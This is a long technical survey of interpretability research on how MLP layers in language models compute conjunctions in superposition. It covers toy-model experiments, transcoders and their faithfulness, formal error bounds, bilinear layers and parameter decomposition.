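Small errors matter more when another layer computes with them. Suppose A is present with a reading of 1.1, and B is absent but has a reading of 0.2. An AND neuron in the next layer should output 0, but it outputs ReLU(1.1 + 0.2 − 1) = 0.3, the sum of the two input errors. If each layer doubles the error, an error of 0.02 grows to 0.64 after five layers, even without new interference.

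Hänni and colleagues correct errors by rounding the neurons, because rounding each feature to 0 or 1 would take at least one nonlinear unit per feature, and there are more features than neurons. Their correction layer rewrites each active feature as a pattern of +1 and −1 on a small random set of coordinates. Since few features are active, every coordinate should then hold a small whole number. A staircase function built from eight ReLUs rounds each value to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2, which removes any error smaller than ⅓.

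This works only if the total error at each coordinate stays below ⅓. With k active features, each coordinate receives errors from about m/√(kd) features. These errors have random signs, so their sum grows with the square root of the number of errors. If each error is about 1/√d and k is small, the total is about √(m/d^1.5), which again limits m to around d^1.5. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this limit is about 11,600 features for a width of 512 and 93,000 for a width of 2,048.

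Hänni and colleagues prove that a network of width about m^(2/3) · k² and depth 2L can imitate a Boolean circuit with m gates per layer and L layers. The network alternates AND layers with correction layers. The proof requires that only k features are active at each stage, and it allows the network to fail on a negligible share of inputs.

Adler and Shavit also correct errors on the neurons. Between computations, they turn every value below ¼ into exactly 0 and every value above ¾ into exactly 1. This takes two ReLU steps:

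y = ReLU(x − ¼), then 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y)

Nothing carries over, so any number of layers can follow one another.

The earlier *Circuits in Superposition* proposal underestimated how much errors would grow over several layers. *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrects the calculations and revises the construction to keep the errors from growing too large. *Block structured computation in superposition* removes the errors completely, but only when exactly one of the small networks is active on each run.

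In a one-layer transformer, the errors go straight to the logits, so no later MLP can amplify them. Two rounds of ANDs with a correction between them would take three MLPs, so a two-layer transformer has no room for the correction. It may work better with the errors left uncorrected, because doubling an error of 0.02 once does little harm. There is some weak evidence that deeper models correct errors. Hänni and colleagues point to follow-up work on GPT-2 Small, which found that changes to an activation vector barely affect the output until they pass a certain size.

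### From Boolean circuits to a GELU layer

The activation function is the least important difference between these constructions and a trained layer. Replacing ReLU with GELU changes the three readings in the 1,000-neuron example from 1.1, 0.2 and 0.03 to 0.95, 0.17 and −0.09. The nonlinear part falls from 0.73 to 0.52, but the cases are still easy to tell apart.

Another problem is that all the proofs assume inputs of 0 or 1, while SAE features vary in strength. As with the single neuron, one input with a strength of 2 is enough to activate every neuron that receives it, so all 99 ANDs that include this input would appear to be true.

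LayerNorm changes the strengths as well. It gives the whole vector a fixed length, so if the active features are equally strong and at right angles to one another, going from three to 12 of them halves each one's reading. A neuron whose bias suits three active features then computes 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 even when both features in its pair are present. Hänni and colleagues also need inputs of equal length for their random layer, but they equalize the lengths with an extra network that adds a random vector and leaves the features' readings almost unchanged.

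The neurons' output also has to pass through W_out, whose null space takes up at least three quarters of GELU-1L's activation space. An AND that a probe can read from the neurons may therefore never reach the logits. Adler and Shavit do account for the output, since their networks have to return the results in compressed form.

Finally, the constructions treat all pairs of features alike and are designed to be correct on all or nearly all allowed inputs. In text, a few features are very common and many are rare, and only some pairs predict anything that their members don't predict separately. Training lowers the average loss, so a model can compute a rare conjunction incorrectly if correcting it would interfere with common ones. The choice of loss can also determine whether features share neurons. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), a small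 network with fewer neurons than features was trained on 100 features. With squared error, it learned half of them perfectly and did not learn the rest, but with the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well.

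## Do trained networks compute this way?

The theory shows that some choice of weights lets a layer compute more functions than it has neurons, but not that training finds such weights. Whether it does is hard to check in a language model because nobody has a list of the true features. Researchers have therefore trained small networks on artificial tasks, where they choose the features and can see which neurons each feature uses.

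### Absolute values with too few neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Each input is usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. No linear function can compute an absolute value, but two ReLU neurons can, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A network with three inputs and six neurons learned exactly this solution, using two neurons for each input.

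The team then trained networks with 100 inputs and only 40 neurons, enough for 20 inputs at two neurons each. They also made the inputs unequal, so that an error on each input counted 80% as much as an error on the one before. The first 20 inputs therefore carried about 99% of the total weight in the loss. Whether neurons took on further inputs depended on how often the inputs were active:

| Chance that an input is active | What the neurons do |
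|---|---|
| 100% or 30% | Each serves one input |
| 10% | A few also respond slightly to other inputs |
| 3% | A small number serve many unimportant inputs |
| 1% or 0.3% | More neurons serve many inputs |
| 0.1% | All neurons serve many inputs |

In the middle of this range, many neurons had a large weight for one main input and small weights for others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from its main input, while its weak activations come from a mixture of inputs. Neurons in language models often show the same pattern.

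Elhage and colleagues also worked out how two inputs can share a neuron. Suppose h = ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂), and the neuron adds ½h to the first output and 2h to the second:

| Active input | h | Added to output 1 | Added to output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| x₂ = −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

The active input's output is correct in both rows. The second input barely changes the first output, but the first input adds a false 4 to the second output. Another neuron corrects this by firing on x₁ and pushing the second output well below zero, so the final ReLU sets it to zero.

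An MLP layer in a transformer has no ReLU after W_out, so its errors go into the residual stream. In a one-layer model, the softmax can play a similar role to the ReLU, because lowering an already unlikely token's logit barely changes the output probabilities. The trick could therefore work there, but in a two-layer model the second layer would read the large negative value from the residual stream.

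### 100 functions from 50 neurons

In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a task called compressed computation, in which all the inputs matter equally. The network has to output x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs x. A residual connection carries x past the neurons, so the network has to compute 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons.

The naive strategy is to give 50 inputs a neuron each and ignore the rest. An ignored input has an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active, because half of its values are negative and have a ReLU of zero, and the squares of the others average 1/3. Averaged over all 100 inputs, the loss is 0.0833. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all inputs alike, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons.

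Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. The network stores the inputs along random directions in 1,000 dimensions, using a fixed matrix W_E, and reads its outputs back along the same directions. Since these overlap slightly, the residual connection delivers a slightly mixed copy of x. To reach the target, the neurons have to produce

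ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − W_E W_Eᵀ

and the entries of M are typically about 0.03 in size. This looks like extra work, but it makes the task easier. Take two inputs and one neuron, with exactly one input active at a time, at either 1 or −1. The table gives the lowest average squared error for two ways of using the neuron:

| | Neuron serves x₁ only | Neuron serves both inputs |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 0.25 | 0.25 |
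| Mixing of 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

Without mixing, the correct outputs are (1, 0) for the first input and (0, 1) for the second. A shared neuron can only output (0.5, 0.5) for both. With mixing, the correct outputs are (1, 0.3) and (0.3, 1). These are more alike, so a shared neuron that outputs (0.65, 0.65) comes closer to each.

Bhagat and colleagues tested the explanation by training a plain network directly on ReLU(x) + Mx. The network reproduced the original results, and replacing M with a random symmetric matrix gave almost the same loss. When the matrix entries were small, the loss fell nearly in proportion to their size. With M set to zero, the network's loss did not fall below 0.0833.

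Braun and colleagues had suggested that the residual connection only helped training. To check this, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with mixing and then continued training it without mixing. The loss immediately rose to the naive level or above. They also found that the neurons' weights lay mostly in the 50 directions that M amplifies. Weights built from a factorization of M and the identity matrix, with no training on the task, also gave a loss below the naive level, though not as low as the trained network's. The paper's title includes "probably" because they could not fully explain the trained weights.

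When only one input is active at a time, the failure without mixing was unavoidable. The network's responses to the 100 positive inputs form a 100 × 100 matrix, which should be the identity. Because the responses pass through 50 neurons, the matrix has a rank of at most 50, meaning that its columns span at most 50 dimensions. Any such matrix differs from the identity by at least 50 in total squared error. The naive strategy of ignoring half of the inputs gives exactly this error, so no way of sharing neurons among inputs could have done better under this loss.

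### A loss that rewards sharing

With the fourth power of the error, a neuron used only for x₁ in the example without mixing still gives a loss of 0.25, but one used for both inputs gives 0.06, because two errors of ½ now add up to much less than one error of 1. Francisco Ferreira da Silva and Stefan Heimersheim, who had supervised the 2025 critique, trained a network with this loss. In the forum version of *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, they credit the idea to a comment by Lucius Bushnaq.

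The researchers removed the residual connection, so there was no mixing to exploit, and made each of the 100 inputs active 2% of the time. With squared error, the 50 neurons again handled half of the inputs. With the fourth power of the error, the network gave every input a code, a set of five to seven neurons that the input activates. An input's weight is about 0.34 on the neurons in its code and −0.02 on the others. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codes, and two codes share about half a neuron on average. The network spread the error evenly over the inputs for every exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8.

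A test confirmed that the codes identify the inputs. When the activations that one input produced were placed on the neurons of another input's code, the strongest output was always the one for the second input. The output weights do little more than invert the input weights.

Given the codes, three numbers describe most of the network: the weight on neurons in a code, the weight on neurons outside it, and the scale of the output. A network rebuilt from these numbers had 1.13 times the trained network's loss, compared with 28 times for the naive strategy. Hand-designed codes worked equally well if they used five neurons per input, shared the neurons evenly and overlapped little. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could not fully explain the remaining difference, which comes from variation in the individual weights.

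This is good evidence that training can find a shared code, but the code is better only under the new loss. The network's response to an active input averages 0.81 of the correct value. A matrix of rank 50 with an average of 0.81 on its diagonal has a total squared difference from the identity of at least 69, compared with 50 for the naive strategy. So with one positive input active, the shared code has at least 38% more squared error. Nearly all of this error comes from small false responses on the other outputs. The researchers report an even error across inputs, but that measure leaves out the false responses because it includes each input's error only while that input is active.

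Language models are trained with cross-entropy loss. Like a fourth-power loss, it penalizes a few large errors much more than many small ones, at least for unlikely tokens. For example, if a token has a true probability of one in 10,000 and the model's logit for it is too high, an error of 8 adds about 600 times as much loss as an error of 2. The ratio would be 16 under squared error and 256 under the fourth power. Training on text can therefore favor MLPs whose features share neurons.

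In the main experiment, each input has its own coordinate, unlike features in a residual stream. In a version closer to a transformer, the researchers stored 1,000 inputs in 500 dimensions and used 500 neurons. The error was again spread fairly evenly. This was also true, though less clearly, with 100 inputs in 50 dimensions. They did not check whether these networks used the same kind of code. It is also an open question whether trained networks with several layers learn to correct errors. Borobia and colleagues mention separate work in which the same two researchers perturbed the activations of large language models and reported evidence that the models correct errors in specific features.

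### A trained layer for every AND

The ReLU of a single input is still simpler than a conjunction. In *Compressed Computation*, Adam Newgas trained a layer of 1,000 neurons to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, with three inputs active. In Hänni and colleagues' construction, each neuron is connected to only some of the inputs, and that share shrinks as the layer gets wider. In the trained layer, every neuron is connected to every input with one of two weights, typically 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. There is no visible pattern in which inputs get which weight.

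For any two inputs, these weights divide the neurons into four groups. With a bias of 0.05 and the other inputs off, a neuron in each group outputs:

| Inputs on | Both weights 0.1 | Only the first 0.1 | Only the second 0.1 | Both −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the outer two columns, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. The groups contain roughly 560, 190, 190 and 60 neurons, so the readout can average out much of the noise from the third active input. Hänni and colleagues' readout for random weights works nearly the same way.

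The layer stayed dense even with 4,950 neurons, enough for each AND to have its own. With about ten or more active inputs, training sometimes failed to find the ANDs, particularly when there were no more neurons than inputs. Those networks just added the two inputs in each pair and multiplied the sum by 0.4, so they output 0, 0.4 or 0.8 when zero, one or two of the pair were active. The best multiplier under Newgas's loss, which gave the three cases equal weight, is 0.4.

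That weighting helped the network because both inputs of a pair are rarely on together. Ordinary training on text doesn't give rare cases this extra weight. The network also had the advantage of a large readout, with 10,000 outputs, one for each ordered pair, and so 10 million weights. W_out in Bricken and colleagues' model has 65,536. The experiment shows that training can form ANDs across shared neurons, but not that a model could pass thousands of them through a residual stream with 128 dimensions.

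The ReLU network used about six neurons per input and the AND network used all 1,000, so a shared computation can be sparse or dense depending on the task. Neither result predicts how many neurons a feature in GELU-1L should involve.

### Tasks closer to predicting tokens

*Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (Gibson, 2026) used a softmax output and a vocabulary much larger than the residual stream's dimension. The network receives the sum of several token vectors, each multiplied by a random positive strength. It must give those tokens equal probability and all others zero, so the MLP has to remove the differences in strength.

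The trained network gives each token a code over the hidden neurons, much as in the fourth-power experiment. The MLP brings every neuron covered by at least one active code to roughly the same value. A token's logit then depends on how much of its code is covered, and the tokens whose codes are completely covered share the probability. Computer scientists call this scheme a Bloom filter. It always includes the tokens that are present, but it also includes an absent token if the codes of the present tokens cover all of its neurons.

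Such accidents quickly become rare as the network grows. With 64 positions and six per code, five tokens typically cover 25 positions, and the chance that these include all six positions of another token's code is about 1 in 420. With 128 positions and 12 per code, the chance falls to about 1 in 195,000.

The trained network made the mistakes this account predicts. On rare sets of tokens, an extra token whose code was fully covered received about the same probability as the correct ones. Tokens with one uncovered position received much less probability. The large input and output weights also fell on exactly the same pairs of tokens and neurons. However, Gibson could not explain why the probabilities were so nearly equal, given how much the individual weights vary, and says there is no evidence that large language models use Bloom filters.

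Of these designs, this one is most like the output side of a one-layer transformer, because it has a softmax and a small residual stream. Its input side is less realistic, because the network only has to recover tokens it has received, while a language model has to predict tokens that have not appeared.

*Computation in Superposition* (2026) studies a task closer to the kind of knowledge a language model stores. The network has to recognize valid pairs of first and last names, which requires detecting conjunctions of two tokens. The researchers first built a network by hand that does this with shared neurons, then trained another on the same task. The trained network only partly used the hand-built mechanism, and some of its neurons worked differently.

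### A digit classifier without clear features

Someone chose the features in all these tasks. Before turning to language models, Anthropic researchers tried dictionary learning on networks that classify small images of handwritten digits, which they expected to be easier. Such a classifier is easy to interpret when it has no hidden layer, because each pixel counts for or against each digit, but with even one hidden layer the neurons looked inscrutable.

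The researchers trained networks with one to three layers of 16 to 64 ReLU neurons. Many of the features they extracted were interpretable. Each of these matched one way of drawing a digit, and its logit weights favored that digit. Superposition would make sense here because each image shows only one digit, so the features rarely interfere. The researchers found no features for parts of digits, such as lines or loops.

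But they could not tell whether the network used these templates or whether dictionary learning had only grouped similar images. If there were, say, 200 true features, the reconstruction error should fall quickly until the dictionary had 200 features and then level off. They found no such leveling off. Accurate reconstruction required either about as many features as images in the data or many active features per image.

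They raised the possibility that small networks have no crisp features to find. The classifier is a poor guide to networks trained on text, since it has only ten outputs and takes pixels instead of tokens as input. Still, it shows that a dictionary can be readable and have sensible effects on the output without settling what the hidden layer computes. In dictionaries for one-layer language models, features also keep splitting into narrower ones as the dictionary grows, with no obvious end.

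### Other ways to share a neuron

Language models can also share neurons in ways that none of the artificial tasks would have revealed. In a one-layer model trained to have sparse activations, Anthropic researchers found a neuron that responded to "it's", to "and/" and to "many of" or "some of". No other neuron distinguished the three cases, but the model still made reasonable predictions for each because the residual stream also carries information past the MLP to the logits.

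The researchers then trained a model in which only the MLP's output reached the logits. One neuron fired weakly on personal pronouns and strongly on the "m" of "diplomacy". At low activation the model predicted words like "was" and "said", and at high activation it predicted "acy". A softmax can separate such cases by the strength of the activation alone. If three tokens have the logits x, 3x − 3 and 5x − 8, where x is the activation, the first is the most likely at x = 1, the second at x = 2 and the third at x = 3.

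Both models were unusual, and the second performed badly. But they show why searching for codes among the neurons could miss part of the computation, and why tests on language models should measure effects on the logits.

### What a decisive test would measure

A test in the 512-neuron model of Bricken and colleagues could start with a list of, say, 2,000 conjunctions, each pairing a current token with a topic or an earlier word. The list should come from the text and not from an SAE, whose own ReLU can create conjunctions. For each one, a researcher would run the MLP on four inputs, with both parts present, with each part alone and with neither, and compute

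interaction = W_U · (m_both − m_first − m_second + m_neither)

where m is the MLP's output. LayerNorm has to stay constant across the four inputs, because it is nonlinear too. The interaction is zero for anything the MLP does linearly. This matters because the MLP may spend effort canceling interference on the direct path from embedding to unembedding, which is the same kind of task as the mixing in compressed computation. Measuring at the logits also excludes activity in the null space of W_out.

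The next step is to subtract each interaction from the logits wherever its conjunction occurs in real text. If the loss rises, computing the conjunction helps the model. More than 512 useful interactions would suggest sharing, but one interaction for "the" in physics might account for both "the" in field theory and "the" in optics. A fair test therefore compares the interactions with the best account that uses at most 512 broader conjunctions, which represents the naive strategy. A second comparison should freeze W_in at random values and train only the rest of the model, since even a random layer contains every AND.

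Removing neurons one at a time would then show how the computation of a conjunction is divided among them. If a conjunction has its own neuron, removing that neuron eliminates the interaction. If five neurons contribute equally, removing one reduces the interaction by about a fifth, and if all 512 contribute equally, by about 0.2%.

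## Can the nonlinear step be rewritten in a form that can be read?

Linearization describes what an MLP does near one input. A description that holds for every input has to deal with the nonlinearity itself, and for a typical feature in GELU-1L that means following hundreds of neurons at once. Researchers have tried three ways around this. They can train a transcoder, a wider layer with few active units, to stand in for the MLP. They can train a new language model with bilinear layers, which multiply pairs of readings together and have no activation function. Or they can keep the model as it is and split its weight matrices into simpler parts, an approach known as parameter decomposition. Each keeps a different part of the description exact:

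| Approach | Exact | Approximate |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | How its features combine to activate later features and change the logits | How well it reproduces the MLP |
| Bilinear layer | The effect of every pair of inputs on every output | Any shortened list of those effects |
| Parameter decomposition | The parts and a small remainder add up to the original weights | Which parts a given input needs |

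As before, "exact" assumes that LayerNorm and the attention weights stay constant.

### Transcoders give each feature a single ReLU

A transcoder has the same form as an MLP with ReLU neurons, but is much wider:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the MLP's input and z holds the feature activations. Training minimizes the squared distance between this output and the real MLP's output, plus an L1 penalty on z. Unlike an SAE on the neurons, a transcoder is trained to match the layer's output, so it doesn't need to represent differences in neuron activations that W_out discards.

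A transcoder is easier to read because each feature passes through one ReLU instead of hundreds of neurons. Before that ReLU, the feature's value is a plain sum. In a two-layer model with a transcoder for each MLP, first-layer feature i directly adds

z_i · (d_i · e_j)

to the value of second-layer feature j at the same token, where d_i is the decoder vector of feature i and e_j is the encoder vector of feature j. The activation z_i depends on the text, but d_i · e_j is a fixed number. If it is 0.5, an activation of 4 adds 2 in any text. In a linearization, the corresponding number changes from one input to the next. Features can also affect each other through attention heads, and there the contribution depends on the attention weight as well. Dunefsky and colleagues take that weight as given and don't explain how the model computes it.

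Gradients did not show whether English surnames would activate the same later feature as Polish ones. With the fixed weights, a researcher can look up the weight from the English-surname feature to that later feature, even if the text contains no English surname. A positive weight could still be interference, or it could connect two features that never occur together, so the researcher needs to check it against real text.

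In a one-layer model there are no earlier transcoder features, so the sum starts from the tokens. The product e_j · E_t is the amount that token t adds to feature j when t is the current token. Dunefsky and colleagues computed this product across the vocabulary for a feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. The top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", mostly endings of Polish and other European surnames.

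To test how much they could learn from the weights, the researchers tried to explain features without looking at any text that activates them. For one feature in the ninth of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, they found contributions from a semicolon at the current token, a year just before it, a surname before that, and an opening parenthesis further back. They guessed that the feature fires on semicolons in citations. The examples that activated it most strongly confirmed the guess, with text like "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

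Transcoders also compared well with SAEs. The researchers inspected 50 features of each kind from Pythia-410M in mixed order, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features, and no pattern in one transcoder feature and four SAE features. In GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models, replacing an MLP's output with a transcoder's raised the loss no more than replacing it with an SAE's at the same number of active features. However, the researchers chose the learning rate for transcoders and used it for SAEs too, which may have disadvantaged the SAEs.

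The substitute is still imperfect. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 Small predicts a later year, partly because of its eleventh MLP. Dunefsky and colleagues kept only the features or neurons in that layer that varied most across such prompts. When they kept fewer than 24, the features preserved the behavior better than the same number of neurons did. The 24th feature raised all years about equally, and adding it made performance drop sharply. Without it, a handful of features recovered most but not all of the original performance.

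### The same outputs by a different mechanism

Accurate outputs don't guarantee that a transcoder works the way the MLP does. The "it is" feature from the discussion of linearization depends on two ReLU neurons, with x1 for "is" and x2 for "it":

original = 4·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5) + 2·ReLU(x1 − 0.5)

A transcoder could replace it with one feature for "is" and another for "it is":

substitute = ReLU(x1) + 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

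| Input | x1, x2 | Original | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| "it is" | 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| "is" without "it" | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "it" without "is" | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| neither | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "it", with "is" at half strength | 0.5, 1 | 0 | 1.5 |

The original and the substitute agree on all four ordinary inputs but disagree on the last, which has weakened readings. LayerNorm can produce such readings when the residual stream holds a lot of other information. The gradients on "it is" also differ, at (6, 4) for the original and (3, 2) for the substitute.

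A transcoder trained as a substitute for an MLP layer can learn something the model doesn't contain. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows this with a model that computes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input, using two ReLUs per coordinate. A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs finds this solution almost exactly. Olah then made one particular input, with 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 in the rest, appear 5% of the time. The transcoder developed a feature that fires on that input and outputs the whole answer at once, and its features for the three separate coordinates shifted to stay off for it.

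The sparsity penalty causes this, because computing the answer for the repeated input takes three active features, while storing a memorized answer takes one. In Olah's experiments, features that store a memorized answer formed when the repetition rate multiplied by the strength of the penalty was high enough.

Real text contains many repeated passages. The SAE features that Bricken and colleagues found for a software license probably reflect a phrase their model had memorized. If a transcoder had a similar feature, we couldn't tell from the feature's activations and outputs alone whether the model had memorized the phrase or only the transcoder had.

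Olah's proposed remedy is to compare slopes as well as outputs. For the absolute-value model, each output depends only on its own input. In the transcoder with the memorized answer, each of the three outputs also depends on the other two inputs. Olah therefore added a penalty on

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes. Multiplying both matrices by random vectors gives a cheap estimate of this penalty. It removed the memorized feature, although the features for the three coordinates remained slightly off. The same penalty would count against the substitute for "it is", because (3, 2) is not (6, 4).

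Olah presents this as a preliminary result with two problems. Training can satisfy the penalty with features that have large weights and very negative biases, which makes them barely active but gives them steep slopes. A perfect match may also be undesirable in a model with superposition, because the neurons that carry one feature also respond slightly to changes in others. However, Piotrowski's comparison with the MLPs' Jacobians showed that the concern does apply to real transcoders.

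Cross-layer transcoders can introduce another kind of error in models with several layers. Their features read the input of one MLP and write to the outputs of that MLP and later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this method on a toy model that computes Boolean functions by known steps. The transcoder matched the model's behavior but represented multi-step computations as sums of single-step ones. In a two-layer language model, this could hide that the second MLP relies on what the first one computed.

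### What a formal proof can guarantee

Testing more texts can't rule out a disagreement like the one in the last row of the table, because it occurs between the inputs that real texts produce. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) use methods from software verification to cover whole regions of inputs. They replace words in a sentence with synonyms, record the resulting activations at a layer, and take the convex region that these activations span. A verifier then proves an upper bound δ on the difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's in any coordinate, anywhere in that region.

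For the "it is" example, the region spanned by the four ordinary inputs is a square. The substitute has no error at the corners, but the smallest error bound that holds across the whole square is 1.5. A very small δ would therefore also be evidence about mechanism, because the substitute would have to behave much like the original function throughout the region, not just at the ordinary inputs.

The error bounds for GPT-2's transcoders are generally larger than those for its SAEs, which only have to copy their input, and they grow in later layers. Ladner and Althoff also searched directly for inputs that produce large errors, and the errors they found grew in later layers too, so a loose proof method does not explain the growth. They consider the errors in later layers arguably too large for meaningful interpretation.

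The paper proves limits on the error for one layer and one neighborhood of inputs at a time. It doesn't prove that any transcoder uses the MLP's mechanism, and the verifier can't yet follow a set of inputs through a whole model. Training against the worst inputs in a region lowered the proven bound by about 90% for one GPT-2 SAE, but nobody has shown that the gain would be as large for a transcoder.

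Ladner and Althoff also measured how stable the readings are when a sentence is reworded. On average, GPT-2's transcoders kept about 18 of their 20 strongest features after one word was replaced with a synonym, and about 14 after a language model rephrased the sentence. GPT-2's SAEs kept only about 11 and five, respectively. In Gemma 2 2B, the transcoders were less stable than the SAEs. These changes aren't all errors, since GPT-2's prediction of the next token also changed after 21% of the single-word replacements.

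### Bilinear layers replace the activation function with a product

A different response is to train models whose MLPs are easier to describe. Lee Sharkey suggested in 2023 that bilinear layers would suit this purpose, and *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) gave an early demonstration. Such a layer computes

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Each neuron takes two readings of its input and outputs their product. With two inputs, a neuron that has the weights (a, b) in W and (c, d) in V outputs

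(a·x1 + b·x2)(c·x1 + d·x2) = ac·x1² + (ad + bc)·x1x2 + bd·x2²

This is a weighted sum of three products: x1 with itself, x1 with x2, and x2 with itself. Adding up the outputs of many neurons gives another weighted sum of the same three products, so we can combine the neurons' weights before running the model on any text.

For example, suppose neuron 1 has the weights (1, 1) in both matrices and neuron 2 has (1, −1) in both. The output is a quarter of neuron 1 minus a quarter of neuron 2:

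| x1 | x2 | Neuron 1 = (x1 + x2)² | Neuron 2 = (x1 − x2)² | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The weights show that the output computes AND even though neither neuron does so alone. When the two neurons' contributions are added, the x1² and x2² terms cancel, and each neuron contributes ½ to the weight on x1x2, so the output is exactly x1x2. With 2,000 neurons the sum would be longer, but the result would still be three numbers, the weights on x1², x2² and x1x2.

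This product makes different errors from the ReLU detector for the same conjunction. When x1 is 2 and x2 is 0, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) gives a false 1, while x1x2 is still 0. But x1x2 is also 1 when both inputs are −1. Without biases, a bilinear layer also can't respond to a single input in proportion to its strength, because doubling all the inputs quadruples the output.

With more inputs, the weights for one output form a symmetric matrix Q, and the output is xᵀQx. The matrix can be split into eigenvectors v_i with eigenvalues λ_i, which gives

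xᵀQx = Σ_i λ_i (v_i · x)²

The eigenvectors don't interact, so keeping only those whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value gives an approximation with few terms. In the example, (1, 1)/√2 has eigenvalue ½ and (1, −1)/√2 has eigenvalue −½. Either input alone activates both eigenvectors equally, and their contributions cancel, while both inputs together activate only the first.

In a one-layer language model, this would supply what the attention-only models lacked. Let Q be the matrix for the logit of "mind". If a head attends from "in" to "keep" with weight A, the MLP's response to the pair adds

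2A · E_inᵀ Q W_O W_V E_keep

to that logit. This number depends on "keep", "in" and "mind" together, as no number in an attention head does. It is also the same difference that the proposed test for conjunctions would measure by running the MLP on four inputs. In a bilinear model, we could read it from the weights.

### What bilinear language models show, and what they cost

In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer bilinear transformer with 33 million parameters on short children's stories. They trained SAEs on an MLP's input and output, then used the weights to compute how each pair of input features affects each output feature.

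One output feature fires on words like "not" and "never" and promotes positive words such as "good" and "safe". Its strongest weights connect a negation feature to a feature that promotes negative words. Neither has much effect on its own, so they form a conjunction. When the feature promoting words like "bad" is active and the current word is "not", the layer promotes words like "good" instead. The matrix of these weights has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, whose contributions cancel when only one input feature is active, as in the two-dimensional example. The conjunction is visible in the MLP's weights, so it isn't a product of the SAE's ReLU.

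Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they picked this case because it was clear. Even so, the two main eigenvectors only approximate the feature, and their correlation with its activation is 0.66, or 0.76 on inputs where it is active. Across features in this model and two larger ones trained on web text, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and two gave most features a correlation above 0.75. A correlation of 0.75 accounts for 56% of the variation, so two eigenvectors capture much of what a feature computes but not all of it.

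The result also depends on the SAE. When Pearce and colleagues trained SAEs on one layer of the largest model, with 335 million parameters, training 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while the share of loss recovered rose only from 0.60 to 0.66. The interaction weights are exact, but in a deep model someone still has to choose which inputs and outputs to examine. This choice is easier in a one-layer model, because the unembedding supplies the output directions and the token embeddings supply many of the input directions. The eigenvectors are a convenient summary, but they are not guaranteed to have a single meaning each, especially since they all have to be at right angles to one another.

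Pearce and colleagues compared bilinear layers with two gated activation functions, ReGLU and SwiGLU, in six-layer models trained on children's stories, and the bilinear layers performed only slightly worse. SwiGLU is common in current language models.

| Training | Bilinear loss | ReGLU loss | SwiGLU loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same amount of time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

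SwiGLU needed 6% less data to reach the bilinear model's loss, but each of its training steps took longer, so its advantage nearly disappeared when both models trained for the same amount of time.

Researchers can convert an existing model to bilinear layers if its neurons already multiply two readings. Pearce and colleagues did this with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters and SwiGLU neurons, by gradually making the activation function linear during 400 million tokens of extra training. The loss ended about 0.05 higher than with the same extra training and no conversion, and the gap was still shrinking. The same procedure wouldn't work on GELU-1L, because its neurons take only one reading each, and making their activation function linear would leave an MLP that detects no conjunctions. Bilinear layers can therefore help researchers build a small model that people can read, but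 they don't make the small models already studied readable.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition applies to any architecture and leaves the model unchanged. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as

W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each term U_c V_cᵀ is a rank-one subcomponent. It computes the scalar V_c · x from its input x and outputs that multiple of the vector U_c. Δ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents don't account for, and training keeps it small. A neuron's row of W_in already has this form, with a U_c that is zero except at that neuron. But U_c can also be nonzero at hundreds of neurons, so a subcomponent can correspond to a feature that no small group of neurons represents. A matrix can also have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

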